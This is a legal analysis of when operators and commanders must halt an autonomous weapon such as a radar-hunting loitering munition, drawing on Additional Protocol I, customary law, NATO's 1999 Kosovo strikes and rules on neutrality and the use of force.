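# The duty to halt an autonomous weapon that exceeds its lawful authority, and how a treaty could state it

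## Autonomous weapons and the limits of their authority

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human decision. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and governments have discussed since 2013 whether international law needs new rules for them. Part of that discussion concerns what the people in charge of a weapon must do when it is about to strike something that nobody authorised it to strike.

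### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of armed conflict and advises governments on it. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic emissions, and it applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile". The user therefore knows what kind of object the weapon is meant to hit, but usually cannot know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the person or vehicle that comes near triggers the explosion.

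The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons, uses nearly the same definition but does not cover mines. At the United Nations the usual term is "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which states add rules on particular weapons. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) provisionally characterises LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that delegations had argued over the word "identify". The ICRC (2026) later urged governments not to weaken or narrow the characterisation.

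A drone that steers itself, or a missile that homes in on a target a person has picked, falls outside all of these definitions. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The expert group reached a similar understanding. According to a United Nations transcript of its September 2026 session, a formation that the attackers identified themselves differs from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses, and a weapon that chooses within a class is a LAWS. So a munition sent to find "enemy radars" is autonomous even though a person chose radars as the target.

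### Weapons in use, and who supervises them

A close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun or short-range missile launcher, usually on a warship, that tracks incoming missiles and fires at them shortly before impact. An active protection system defends a tank or other vehicle in a similar way, by intercepting incoming rockets and missiles. The crew is on or near the platform, and nearly everything that matches the target profile is a projectile. According to the ICRC, human users supervise these defensive systems and can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary.

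The Pentagon has a separate category, "operator-supervised" AWS, for weapons that let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It exempts these weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects that arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to deal with one at a time. Supervision is also weakest in those conditions, because an operator may have only seconds to intervene.

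Loitering munitions are explosive drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive on. Some hunt for radars by their emissions. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security analysis, calls it arguably an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. The same analysis describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can operate where jamming has cut off radio control, and it reportedly finds and strikes targets without an operator.

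A munition's technical abilities do not determine how much human supervision it gets. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a person who watches and can step in. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator must approve each strike, which is stricter. This puts a person "in the loop" and makes the same aircraft semi-autonomous in use. Outsiders can find it hard to tell how a weapon was supervised, as with the Turkish Kargu-2. After a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. American policy does not require a person to approve each strike, and Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the supposed "human in the loop" requirement as nonexistent.

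Militaries still use AWS fairly cautiously. The ICRC finds that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. It also says these constraints are loosening, partly because of loitering munitions. Loitering munitions are the most instructive type for a duty to stop a weapon, because they travel away from the operator and much can change between release and strike.

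### Where a weapon's authority comes from

A machine has no legal authority of its own. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, binds states, armed groups and individual people. The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law can work only through what human beings decide and do. Software may carry out technical tasks, but a person always makes the decision to launch, and people remain answerable for judging whether the attack is lawful. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that, according to the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, some governments want new rules because the existing obligations fall on states and individuals rather than machines. Saying that a weapon "exceeds its authority" is therefore shorthand for saying that it is about to do something its users had no right, or no permission, to do with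 it.

The law of attack sets some of the limits on those users. They may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The civilian harm they expect must not be excessive in relation to that advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, including doing what they can to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A military radar qualifies as a military objective by nature, but a hotel qualifies only while troops are using it, which is why the ICRC wants a treaty to confine AWS to objects that qualify by nature.

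Other limits come from a state's own orders. Rules of engagement set when, where and against what its forces may use force, and are often narrower than the law. The Pentagon requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an AWS to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Its term "unintended engagement" covers force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, which can include lawful targets.

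(The American text dates from January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid revision, including any change that would curtail human judgement over the use of force.)

Within those orders the commander sets an area, a period and a type of target for the mission. American policy requires the weapon to be designed to complete its engagements within the intended time and area, and to break off or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot. The ICRC also attaches legal weight to these limits. Since users cannot know which object will trigger a strike, they have to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Tight limits make that assessment possible. If the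 weapon then strikes outside the area, nobody has assessed that strike, even if the target later proves lawful.

Finally, an armed conflict must exist, and the target must belong to the opposing side. IHL regulates attacks between parties already fighting. A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force against another state at all.

These limits differ in who can change them. A commander with the necessary authority can widen the area or extend the time by giving a new order. No order can turn a civilian object into a lawful target, and an officer running a drone mission has no authority to take the country to war with a neighbour.

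### One munition, four ways to go wrong

Suppose an army releases a loitering munition against enemy air-defence radars. It is allowed to search a box 20 km by 20 km for one hour. The *operator* is the person who activates the munition and supervises it from a ground station. The *commander* is the officer who has authority over the operator and the mission, and who chose the box, the time limit and the type of target. In each of the following cases, the munition is about to strike.

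| Case | The target | The limit at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A | The radar of a civilian airport, inside the box | The law of attack |
| B | A real enemy air-defence radar, outside the box | The commander's orders |
| C | A military radar in a neighbouring state that is not at war | The box, and the absence of any armed conflict with that state |
| D | An enemy radar inside the box and within the hour, after a ceasefire has taken effect | The ceasefire, and any order that carries it out |

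Case A assumes that the enemy does not use the airport's radar for military purposes. If the radar guided enemy warplanes, it could become a military objective, and a stored profile of radar emissions would be a poor way to distinguish military from civilian use.

All of these cases can occur without a malfunction. In case A, the munition may be working as designed, with a target profile broad enough to include the wrong kind of radar. In cases B and C, a navigation fault could take it outside the box, but so could false positioning signals from the enemy, a form of the "spoofing" that the ICRC lists among the dangers of using AWS in war. In case D, the munition is working correctly. The target, place and time all match its instructions, and only the political situation has changed.

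Who or what can detect the problem also differs from case to case. The munition's instruments may show that it has left the box, but they will not show that the radar ahead belongs to a civilian airport. An operator with a map might see that at once. News of a ceasefire will probably reach the commander first, and it helps only if the commander passes it on before the hour is up.

The legal duty to call off an attack also depends on when the attack begins, and opinions differ on this. The ICRC argues that each engagement by an AWS is an attack that starts at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the assessments the law demands. It supports this view with the CCW's rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On this view, the munition is part of an attack throughout its hour in the air, so there is an attack to call off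 from the start. If the attack began only when the munition fixed on a particular radar, the time for calling it off might be limited to the final dive.

### Stopping, watching and keeping the means

Discussions of human control tend to combine several obligations. In one sentence of its paper, for example, the ICRC reasons that users can cancel or suspend an attack only if designers have made the weapon so that a person can monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate it in time. This is sound engineering advice, since each ability is of little use without the others, but treating the obligations separately makes it easier to work out who has broken which rule.

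The *duty to halt* is the obligation to stop the weapon when it is about to act outside its lawful authority. It falls on whoever knows of the problem and can act. If the operator in case A saw the airport on the screen, had a working radio link to the munition, and did nothing, that would be a failure to halt.

The operator has a *duty to watch* for the whole hour, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the operator has walked away from the ground station when the munition dives on the airport's radar, nobody has knowingly let it happen. A duty to halt that depended only on what the operator knew would not cover this case, and would give operators a reason not to look.

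The *duty to keep the means* begins long before the mission, because it requires that a working way to stop the weapon exist. Suppose the operator sees the mistake but cannot stop the weapon, because the army bought a munition with no abort command or the commander sent it beyond radio range. The operator cannot be at fault for that failure. Any fault lies with the people who designed, bought or launched the weapon in that condition, who may be far from the fighting.

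American policy already contains parts of the two supporting duties, mostly as design requirements. The interface of an AWS must give operators transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also require that deployed systems can be disengaged or deactivated if they show unintended behaviour. The directive requires the people who use the weapon to take "appropriate care" and to comply with the law and the rules of engagement. It leaves open whether care includes staying at the screen for the full hour, and whether an officer may launch a munition that nobody can recall.

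Governments dispute how much of this existing law already covers. *Human Responsibility Retained*, a 2026 article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes the adequacy of present IHL as a central question of the Geneva talks. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, ending three years of work, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. The group had agreed on elements for an international instrument but not on whether that instrument should be binding. Does existing law require the operator and the commander to stop the munition when it turns towards the wrong radar, or towards the right one on the wrong side of a border or a ceasefire? If it does not cover all four cases, how should a treaty state the duty?

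## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Existing law comes closest to a duty to halt an autonomous weapon in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I (AP I), the 1977 treaty that sets out most rules on attacks in wars between states. Article 57 lists the precautions that attackers must take to spare civilians. Most apply before an attack, when attackers must check the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and abandon a plan if the expected harm would be excessive. Under paragraph 2(b), which covers facts that emerge later, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack might be suspended, for instance, while someone checks the target again.

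### Two versions of the rule

Customary law binds states that have not joined AP I, including the United States. It consists of rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as law. The ICRC set out the customary rules of armed conflict in a 2005 study, and Rule 19 is its version of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

| | Article 57(2)(b) of AP I | Rule 19 of the ICRC study |
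|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody named | Each party to the conflict |
| What they must do | Cancel or suspend the attack | Do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it |
| Grounds | The target is not a military objective; it has special protection; civilian harm would be excessive | The target is not a military objective; civilian harm would be excessive |
| Conflicts covered | Mainly wars between states | Wars between states and internal armed conflicts |

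Unlike AP I, Rule 19 does not list special protection as a ground for cancelling or suspending an attack, but this rarely matters. A hospital has special protection, but it is also not a military objective, so both rules cover it. The omission can matter for a dam, which may qualify as a military objective and still be off limits under AP I if destroying it would release a deadly flood.

The word "feasible" matters more, because without it the treaty, read literally, obliges attackers to stop an unlawful attack even if they cannot. The ICRC's position paper instead cites both the treaty and the customary rule for a single duty to do everything feasible. This is a large concession to attackers who use autonomous weapons, since they cannot call off a munition that has no abort command.

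Article 57(2)(a), on planning, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but paragraph 2(b), on cancelling or suspending an attack, does not specify who must act. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study of the duty to verify targets, notes that the ICRC's 1973 draft dealt separately with the people who launch an attack. The drafters explained that earlier observations might turn out to be partly wrong and that circumstances might have changed profoundly since the planning. They were thinking of the people closest to the attack when new facts arrive. Since the final text names nobody, the sensible reading is that it binds anyone who has both the knowledge and the power to stop the attack. In the example of the loitering munition sent against enemy radars, that means the operator at the ground station as well as the commander.

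*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar view of the duty to verify targets. Eric Talbot Jensen, one of the experts behind the manual, quotes their view in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that people other than the planners must take "appropriate steps" if they learn that a target may be protected. The experts also recognised that the person who carries out an attack sometimes knows nothing about the target's character and so can do little.

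Even lawyers who oppose new restrictions on autonomous weapons accept that the rule binds states outside AP I. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), writing from the US Naval War College, argue against a ban but treat Article 57 as a statement of customary law that applies fully to these weapons. Jensen denies that the law requires human judgement in targeting, but still describes the precautions in Article 57(2) as binding on all states. These writers summarise the duty to cancel as covering attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and leave out attacks on targets that are not military. The omission has little practical effect, because the basic ban on attacking civilian objects would apply anyway. The serious disagreement is about what the rule requires of someone who has already released the weapon.

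### What has to become apparent

AP I does not define "apparent". The word suggests more than suspicion but less than proof, and it makes the duty depend on what somebody perceives. The nearest guidance concerns doubt before an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. According to Sari, national manuals set different thresholds. Britain gives the target the benefit of "substantial doubt", Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on AP I is stricter, calling for attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight.

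An attacker needs adequate grounds for believing a target lawful before attacking it, but once the attack is under way, paragraph 2(b) requires the attacker to stop only when it has become apparent that those grounds were wrong. An operator who starts to have doubts while the munition is in the air is therefore not yet required to cancel the attack. Sari partly closes this gap by arguing that the duty to verify the target continues until the engagement itself. He cites British, Danish and Norwegian manuals that require forces to keep reassessing approved targets. On this view, the doubtful operator would have to do whatever is feasible to find out more, even before the duty to cancel arises.

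The bombing of vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo on 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, shows how much the difference between doubt and awareness can matter. Some 70 to 75 people died. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reconstructed the attack. It found that the first bomb fell at about 11:10 and others followed at 11:48 and 12:19. One aircraft appears to have dropped three more between 12:35 and 12:45. At around 12:40 someone raised a doubt about the target, because Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. The order to suspend attacks until the target could be verified came at around 13:00.

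The committee recommended no investigation, observing that the attack ceased as soon as the crews became aware of civilians. By its own chronology, about twenty minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to suspend, so it evidently treated awareness, rather than doubt, as the trigger for the duty. NATO acknowledged that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, although they had looked military to the pilots' naked eyes from 15,000 feet. The video had therefore recorded signs of civilians that the crews did not notice. This is more likely to happen with a loitering munition, because its camera may show a civilian airport clearly while nobody is watching the screen. In that case it is hard to say that anything has become apparent, unless the law also required somebody to look.

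### Feasibility and the bridge at Grdelica

Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. States wrote this definition into the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, and several repeated it in declarations when they joined AP I. The standard requires effort rather than a guaranteed result. According to Sari, negotiators considered a draft under which planners "shall ensure" that they had correctly identified their targets. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference settled on "everything feasible".

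Military considerations can include danger to the attacker's own forces and competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, attackers must accept greater risk to protect civilians only if a reasonable attacker in their position would do so. Stopping a munition already in the air seldom endangers anyone on the attacker's side, so the usual obstacles to fulfilling the duty to cancel are limited time and equipment.

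The best-documented attack that its operator had only seconds to stop took place at the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. On 12 April 1999, at about 11:40, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge as a five-carriage passenger train from Belgrade approached. The bomb hit the train. The aircraft then released a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, which also hit parts of the train. The tribunal's committee counted at least ten dead and fifteen injured.

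General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, explained the strike to the press the next day. He said the pilot had launched the bomb from many miles away and was guiding it by a screen about five inches wide, concentrating on the aim point. With "less than a second to go", the pilot saw movement, which was the train, but it was too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied NATO's published footage, challenged this account in a technical report. He questioned the speed at which the video showed events unfolding and concluded that the person guiding the bomb had considerably more time. Wenz also thought that this person was a weapons officer in the back seat of a two-seat aircraft and had hit the train deliberately.

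The committee found it irrelevant which member of the crew had guided the bomb. It reasoned that even on Wenz's estimate, the controller probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, while flying in a fast aircraft through a combat zone and handling other tasks. It also found from the video that the crosshairs had stayed on the bridge throughout and that the train came into view only while the bomb was falling. It concluded that the bridge was a legitimate military objective, that the controller had very little time to recognise the train's arrival and failed to do so, and that the evidence on the first bomb did not justify an investigation.

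Under this reasoning, the controller is judged by what was possible in the seconds after release. In discussing the strike, the committee does not consider whether the planners could have checked for trains beforehand or chosen a weapon that its controller could divert later in its fall. Applied to an autonomous weapon, the same reasoning would excuse almost any failure to intervene in the final seconds, even if the choice of weapon had made intervention impossible.

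A lack of time does not explain why the pilot dropped the second bomb. Clark said that the pilot realised he had hit the train, believed he still had to complete his mission, and circled back to strike the end of the bridge opposite the one the train had come from. Smoke and cloud then kept him from seeing that the train had slid forward. The committee disagreed on whether this was reckless, but agreed that the incident did not meet its criteria for opening an investigation. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) put the deaths at twelve and faulted NATO for not suspending the attack once it was evident that civilians had been hit.

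Amnesty has the stronger case here. A decision not to open a criminal investigation does not establish that the strike was lawful. The crew now knew that a damaged passenger train was on or beside the target. The bridge was still a military objective, but the attack could lawfully continue only if the further harm to passengers was not excessive compared with the value of cutting the line at that moment. Nothing in Clark's explanation indicates that anyone weighed this.

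### How long an attack lasts

A pilot must decide again before releasing a second bomb, but an autonomous weapon may strike several times after a single activation without another human decision. It therefore matters whether the attack that someone began at activation is still going on. AP I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence ...". That definition is adequate for a soldier firing a rifle, but it leaves unclear when an attack begins and ends for a munition that may strike an hour after its release.

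In a 2021 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Sari summarises, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac identify several points at which an attack might begin. These include when a person activates the weapon and it starts comparing sensor readings with its target profiles, when the weapon identifies something as a potential target, and when it selects that target for the use of force. Diego Mauri, another legal scholar whom Sari cites, holds that the attack begins only when the weapon releases force against the selected target.

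Suppose the army releases six radar-hunting munitions with one command. If each attack began at activation, as the ICRC holds, the duty to cancel covers all six from release until the last one has struck or come down. If two hit enemy radars and the third dives on the civilian airport, the operator has evidence that the other three may make the same mistake, because they carry the same target profile. If it is now apparent that they will, the operator must hold them back, even though none of them has yet selected a target. If an attack began only when a munition selected a target, there would be no attack to cancel between strikes. Article 57(1) would still require the army to take constant care to spare civilians, because that obligation covers military operations generally, but it is much vaguer than a duty to stop the attack.

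States also disagree about whether several strikes can count as one attack when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The ICRC accepts that a commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of a wider attack, provided that the strikes are related and the attack is a finite event with defined limits. Its example, almost identical to the one used here, is loitering munitions hunting radars as part of an assault on an enemy's air-defence system. Destroying one radar may be worth more if bombers are about to fly through the gap, so more civilian harm is tolerable before the attack must stop. But if the bombers turn back, the remaining radars lose much of their value as targets, and a strike that was proportionate when the munition was released may now have to be cancelled. The commander will probably know that the bombers have turned back, but the munition will not detect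 it.

Sari rejects activation as the decisive moment for most precautions. He argues that nobody can weigh the harm from a strike before there is a particular target in a particular place, and an autonomous weapon has no such target until it selects one. He concludes that the attacker cannot complete several of its obligations at activation and must carry them out afterwards. His argument undermines the idea that an army can satisfy the law entirely by careful planning and then leave the weapon to operate on its own, though it does not settle when the attack begins for the purposes of paragraph 2(b).

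### Must anyone watch, and must the weapon be stoppable?

The wording of the rule favours a narrow answer. Attackers must stop when unlawfulness becomes apparent, but the paragraph does not expressly require them to look for it or to use a weapon that can be stopped. The history of warfare also supports this answer. Jensen observes that nobody can call back a missile or an artillery shell, and he quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem to the first rock thrown in anger. They describe the essence of a projectile weapon as "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch". On this argument, the attacker must keep checking and be ready to cancel until launch, but the duty no longer applies afterwards because the attack cannot be stopped. If artillery is lawful, a loitering munition with no abort command can be lawful too.

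Jensen does not take the argument that far. He writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether on evidence from outside or on evidence the weapon has gathered itself. He calls this partly a design requirement, which states should test when they review the legality of a new weapon. He does not explain why an autonomous munition must meet a standard that a shell need not. The likely reason is that an autonomous munition, unlike a shell, can keep taking in information after launch. Jensen's requirement would also allow the weapon to cancel the attack, so it does not by itself oblige anyone to supervise. Cancellation by the weapon would be enough in some cases. The manufacturer of the Harpy says that the munition breaks off its dive if the target radar stops transmitting. But if the munition were diving at a civilian airport radar that kept transmitting,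 a person would have to cancel the attack.

Schmitt and Thurnher place the main safeguard in the commander's earlier decision to send the weapon into battle. The commander must understand the weapon's limits and the values programmed into it, and must judge whether it will act lawfully in that place. In most cases its instructions become fixed at launch or when it can no longer be reached by radio. The longer it then operates, the greater the risk of unforeseen results and, generally, the less reasonable the decision to use it. They give the example of a weapon programmed around civilians' daily routines in the target area, which may have changed by the time it strikes. Commanders who send weapons under water or into heavy jamming should assume that launch is their last chance to exercise judgement.

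They combine this with a strict rule on the choice of weapon. If an autonomous weapon is likely to cause more civilian harm than an available human-controlled one, the law forbids using the autonomous weapon unless the alternative would reduce the chance of success or significantly endanger its operator. This rule can protect civilians well at launch, but it does not help much if the decision to launch was reasonable, circumstances change unexpectedly forty minutes later, and no one has kept any control over the attack.

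The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. The ICRC infers that instructions given in advance cannot be sufficient on their own, since the law would otherwise not need a continuing duty. Attackers must therefore collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The ICRC also bases on this duty its view that a person must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time.

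If a weapon cannot offer this, the ICRC requires it instead to have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that makes it inert once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched. The ICRC adds that such technical features alone do not satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. This qualification is necessary because a timer that destroys the munition after an hour keeps it from remaining a hazard or striking the next day, but does not protect an airport that the munition reaches after twenty minutes. According to the SIPRI report that Sari cites, some states have gone further and hold that pre-programmed fail-safe and self-destruct mechanisms cannot replace the attacker's own evaluation of the target.

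The ICRC denies that attackers can rely on the limitations of a weapon they chose. In deciding what was feasible, it counts precautions that a different weapon would have allowed. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and the attacker could feasibly have used another that let a person step in, the rules on precautions "may require" the other weapon. The same applies to a choice between two autonomous weapons when only one can be deactivated rapidly. This answers the objection that stopping a munition without an abort command is never feasible, because it applies the test at the time the attacker chooses the weapon.

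The comparison with artillery now looks weaker. A gunner normally fires at a location that someone has chosen and assessed, and the shell lands soon afterwards, so the assessment has little time to go out of date. A loitering munition may search for an hour and choose among objects that no one has assessed individually. Long-range missiles are a better analogy for those who resist a duty to intervene. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American air-launched cruise missile, the AGM-129A, with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At subsonic speed, flying that far takes more than two and a half hours, and circumstances at the target can change a great deal in that time. Yet a person picked the target, so planners know which place to study before launch and observe during the flight, whereas with a loitering munition they know only the area it will search.

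Sari agrees with the ICRC that important obligations remain after activation, but disagrees that people must always perform them. He argues that Article 57 binds those who plan or decide upon an attack but does not specify what instruments they may use to comply. He sees three ways to meet the remaining obligations. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who decides whether to cancel or suspend the attack, which slows it. The weapon can make that decision itself, although he doubts that present systems could weigh civilian harm properly. Or its designers can program it to break off whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians, which is safer but makes it much less useful. Sari thinks that, all else being equal, the law requires people to be involved if they can verify a target more reliably than the machine and it is feasible for them to do so, but not if the delay would destroy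 the military value of the attack.

There is good support for a duty to watch, but only as far as watching is feasible. It rests on the duties of constant care and verification as much as on paragraph 2(b). The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign took a compatible view, concluding that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. An operator who has a live video feed and nothing more urgent to do can hardly argue that watching it was not feasible. The position is less clear if the munition is flying through jamming, or if one operator is responsible for dozens of munitions. The SIPRI report treats as an open question whether attackers have any duty to keep their assessment current after activation.

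The duty to keep the means of stopping the weapon has a weaker basis, because it applies only if the army had a suitable alternative to compare the weapon with. Schmitt and Thurnher would count readily available systems as alternatives. An army that had bought only munitions it could not recall might have no such alternative when it attacked, and the rules on choosing weapons would not clearly oblige it to have bought ones it could recall. Jensen's design requirement would address the problem at the review stage, but it is one lawyer's reading of the rule. The ICRC acknowledges that states differ over which limits follow from existing law, and gives this as a reason for writing new rules.

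### The civilian radar and the radar outside the box

In case A the radar belongs to a civilian airport, so it is not a military objective, which is a clear ground for cancelling the attack. If the operator sees the airport on the screen and has a working link and enough time, both versions of the rule require the operator to break off the attack. A commander who learns of the mistake has the same obligation and must get the order to the operator. Neither needs to consider how valuable the radar might be, because no military advantage can justify attacking a civilian object.

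The duty is less certain to apply when the operator is less able to stop the attack. If nobody is at the ground station, paragraph 2(b) alone may not apply, and the breach is the failure to gather available information. If the munition has no abort command, Rule 19 requires nothing more of the operator at that point. If the operator has only a second or two to react, the Grdelica reasoning would probably excuse a failure to do so.

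In many versions of case A, the army would already have broken the law at launch, because maps would have shown that the airport was there. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack, which IHL prohibits, to activate an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle when one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The same would apply to a munition that cannot distinguish an airport's radar from an air-defence radar. The duty to cancel matters most when the planning was sound but the facts changed, for instance because the airport replaced its equipment and the new signal matches the stored profile.

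In case B the munition has left the box and is diving on a real enemy air-defence radar. The operator sees this on the map display and has a good link and time to act. None of the grounds in paragraph 2(b) applies. The radar is a military objective by nature and has no special protection, and if it stands alone on a hill, no civilian harm is expected. Both texts require attackers to stop when the target or the expected civilian harm makes the attack unlawful, but not merely because the weapon has gone somewhere its commander did not send it.

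The box still matters indirectly in law, because nobody assessed strikes outside it and so nobody knows what surrounds the radar on the hill. If the operator notices houses nearby, it may become apparent that the strike would cause excessive harm, and the duty to cancel then applies in the ordinary way. The continuing duty to verify also gives the operator a reason to pause the attack and check. But if the check shows that the radar is real and the hill is otherwise empty, the operator can let the munition strike without breaching Article 57(2)(b) or Rule 19. Any duty to stop it must then come from the commander's orders or from another part of the law.

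## Strikes outside orders, outside the conflict or on another state

The duty to cancel an attack does not cover the lone enemy radar on the hill (case B). It is also of little use for the radar across the border (case C) and the enemy radar after a ceasefire (case D).

### Orders and the radar on the hill

The box is binding because the commander ordered it, and military law everywhere punishes disobedience. In the American forces, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order or regulation, or to be derelict in one's duties, including through carelessness. An operator who watches the munition leave the box and lets it strike risks both charges, and one who has left the ground station risks a charge of dereliction. Military discipline is therefore a more direct basis for a duty to watch the munition than the law of attack is.

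In case B, the operator's duty to halt is only as strict as the state's own orders make it. An instruction to search a certain box for an hour specifies where the munition may go, but not what to do if it goes somewhere else. Rules of engagement may fill the gap, for example by requiring approval for any strike outside the assigned area. The operator then has to call the commander or, if there is no time, abort. But the commander can approve the strike once someone has checked that no civilians are near the hill, and international law does not prohibit this.

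Article 43 of AP I also requires armed forces to have a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct and a disciplinary system that enforces, "inter alia", the law of armed conflict. A state may use discipline to enforce other rules, but the treaty obliges it to enforce only that law, which does not include an order about a search area. One stray strike on a lawful target therefore does not breach Article 43. One could argue that a commander who releases munitions nobody can direct is not exercising responsible command, but the article concerns control over people, not munitions.

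Such a strike can still do serious damage. In the 2020 law-review article *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys cites a warning by Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy. Scharre feared that a weapon might hit a legitimate enemy target when its operator did not intend to engage, with severe consequences in a crisis. The commander may have left the hill out of the box on purpose, perhaps because friendly troops were close by.

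### Across the border

In case C the munition is about to hit a military radar in a neighbouring state that is at peace. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack, authorisation by the Security Council and the consent of the state concerned, and none applies here. Governments have paid this body of law little attention when discussing autonomous weapons. Leys found nothing about it in the papers that the United States, Russia and China gave the CCW's expert group in 2017 and 2018, or in the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

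The neighbour is also neutral. Hague Convention V of 1907 declares neutral territory inviolable and forbids the warring parties to move troops or munitions across it. The army therefore breaches the Convention when its munition crosses the border, even if the munition has not yet found a radar. A neutral state may resist such violations by force without committing a hostile act.

A munition that only crosses a border is probably not a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, a study of unintended strikes by AI systems, argues that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter concerns harmful effects. States do not treat military overflights as breaches of the article, and in 1960 the Security Council rejected a Soviet proposal to condemn the flight of an American U-2 spy plane as aggression. Buchan accepts that sending a military AI system into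 another state's airspace may be an unlawful threat of force. Either way, the operator has a reason to turn the munition back at the border and should not wait for it to dive.

The duty to cancel an attack may apply here too, because a neutral state's radar contributes nothing to the enemy's military action and so is arguably not a military objective. But AP I defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", and the neutral state is not an adversary. The reading that applies the duty seems better, since the army launched the attack against an adversary and the munition went astray, but few lawyers would want to base the whole duty to halt a weapon on that reading.

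### Whether an accident is a use of force

The army did not mean to strike the neighbour, and Article 2(4) does not specify whether a breach requires intent. According to Buchan, most specialists think a state breaches it only by using force intentionally. The few who go into detail generally require an intention to use force against the particular state affected. Buchan rejects every version of the intent requirement and proposes a test of foreseeability. The table applies the competing tests to case C and to a missile that goes off by accident during maintenance.

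| What makes the strike a breach | Munition strays and hits the neighbour's radar | Missile launches by accident and lands abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to hit that specific target | No breach | No breach |
| Intention to use force against that state | No breach | No breach |
| Intention to use force against anyone | Breach | No breach |
| Foreseeable harm, whatever the intention | Breach if a reasonable state would have foreseen it | Breach if a reasonable state would have foreseen it |

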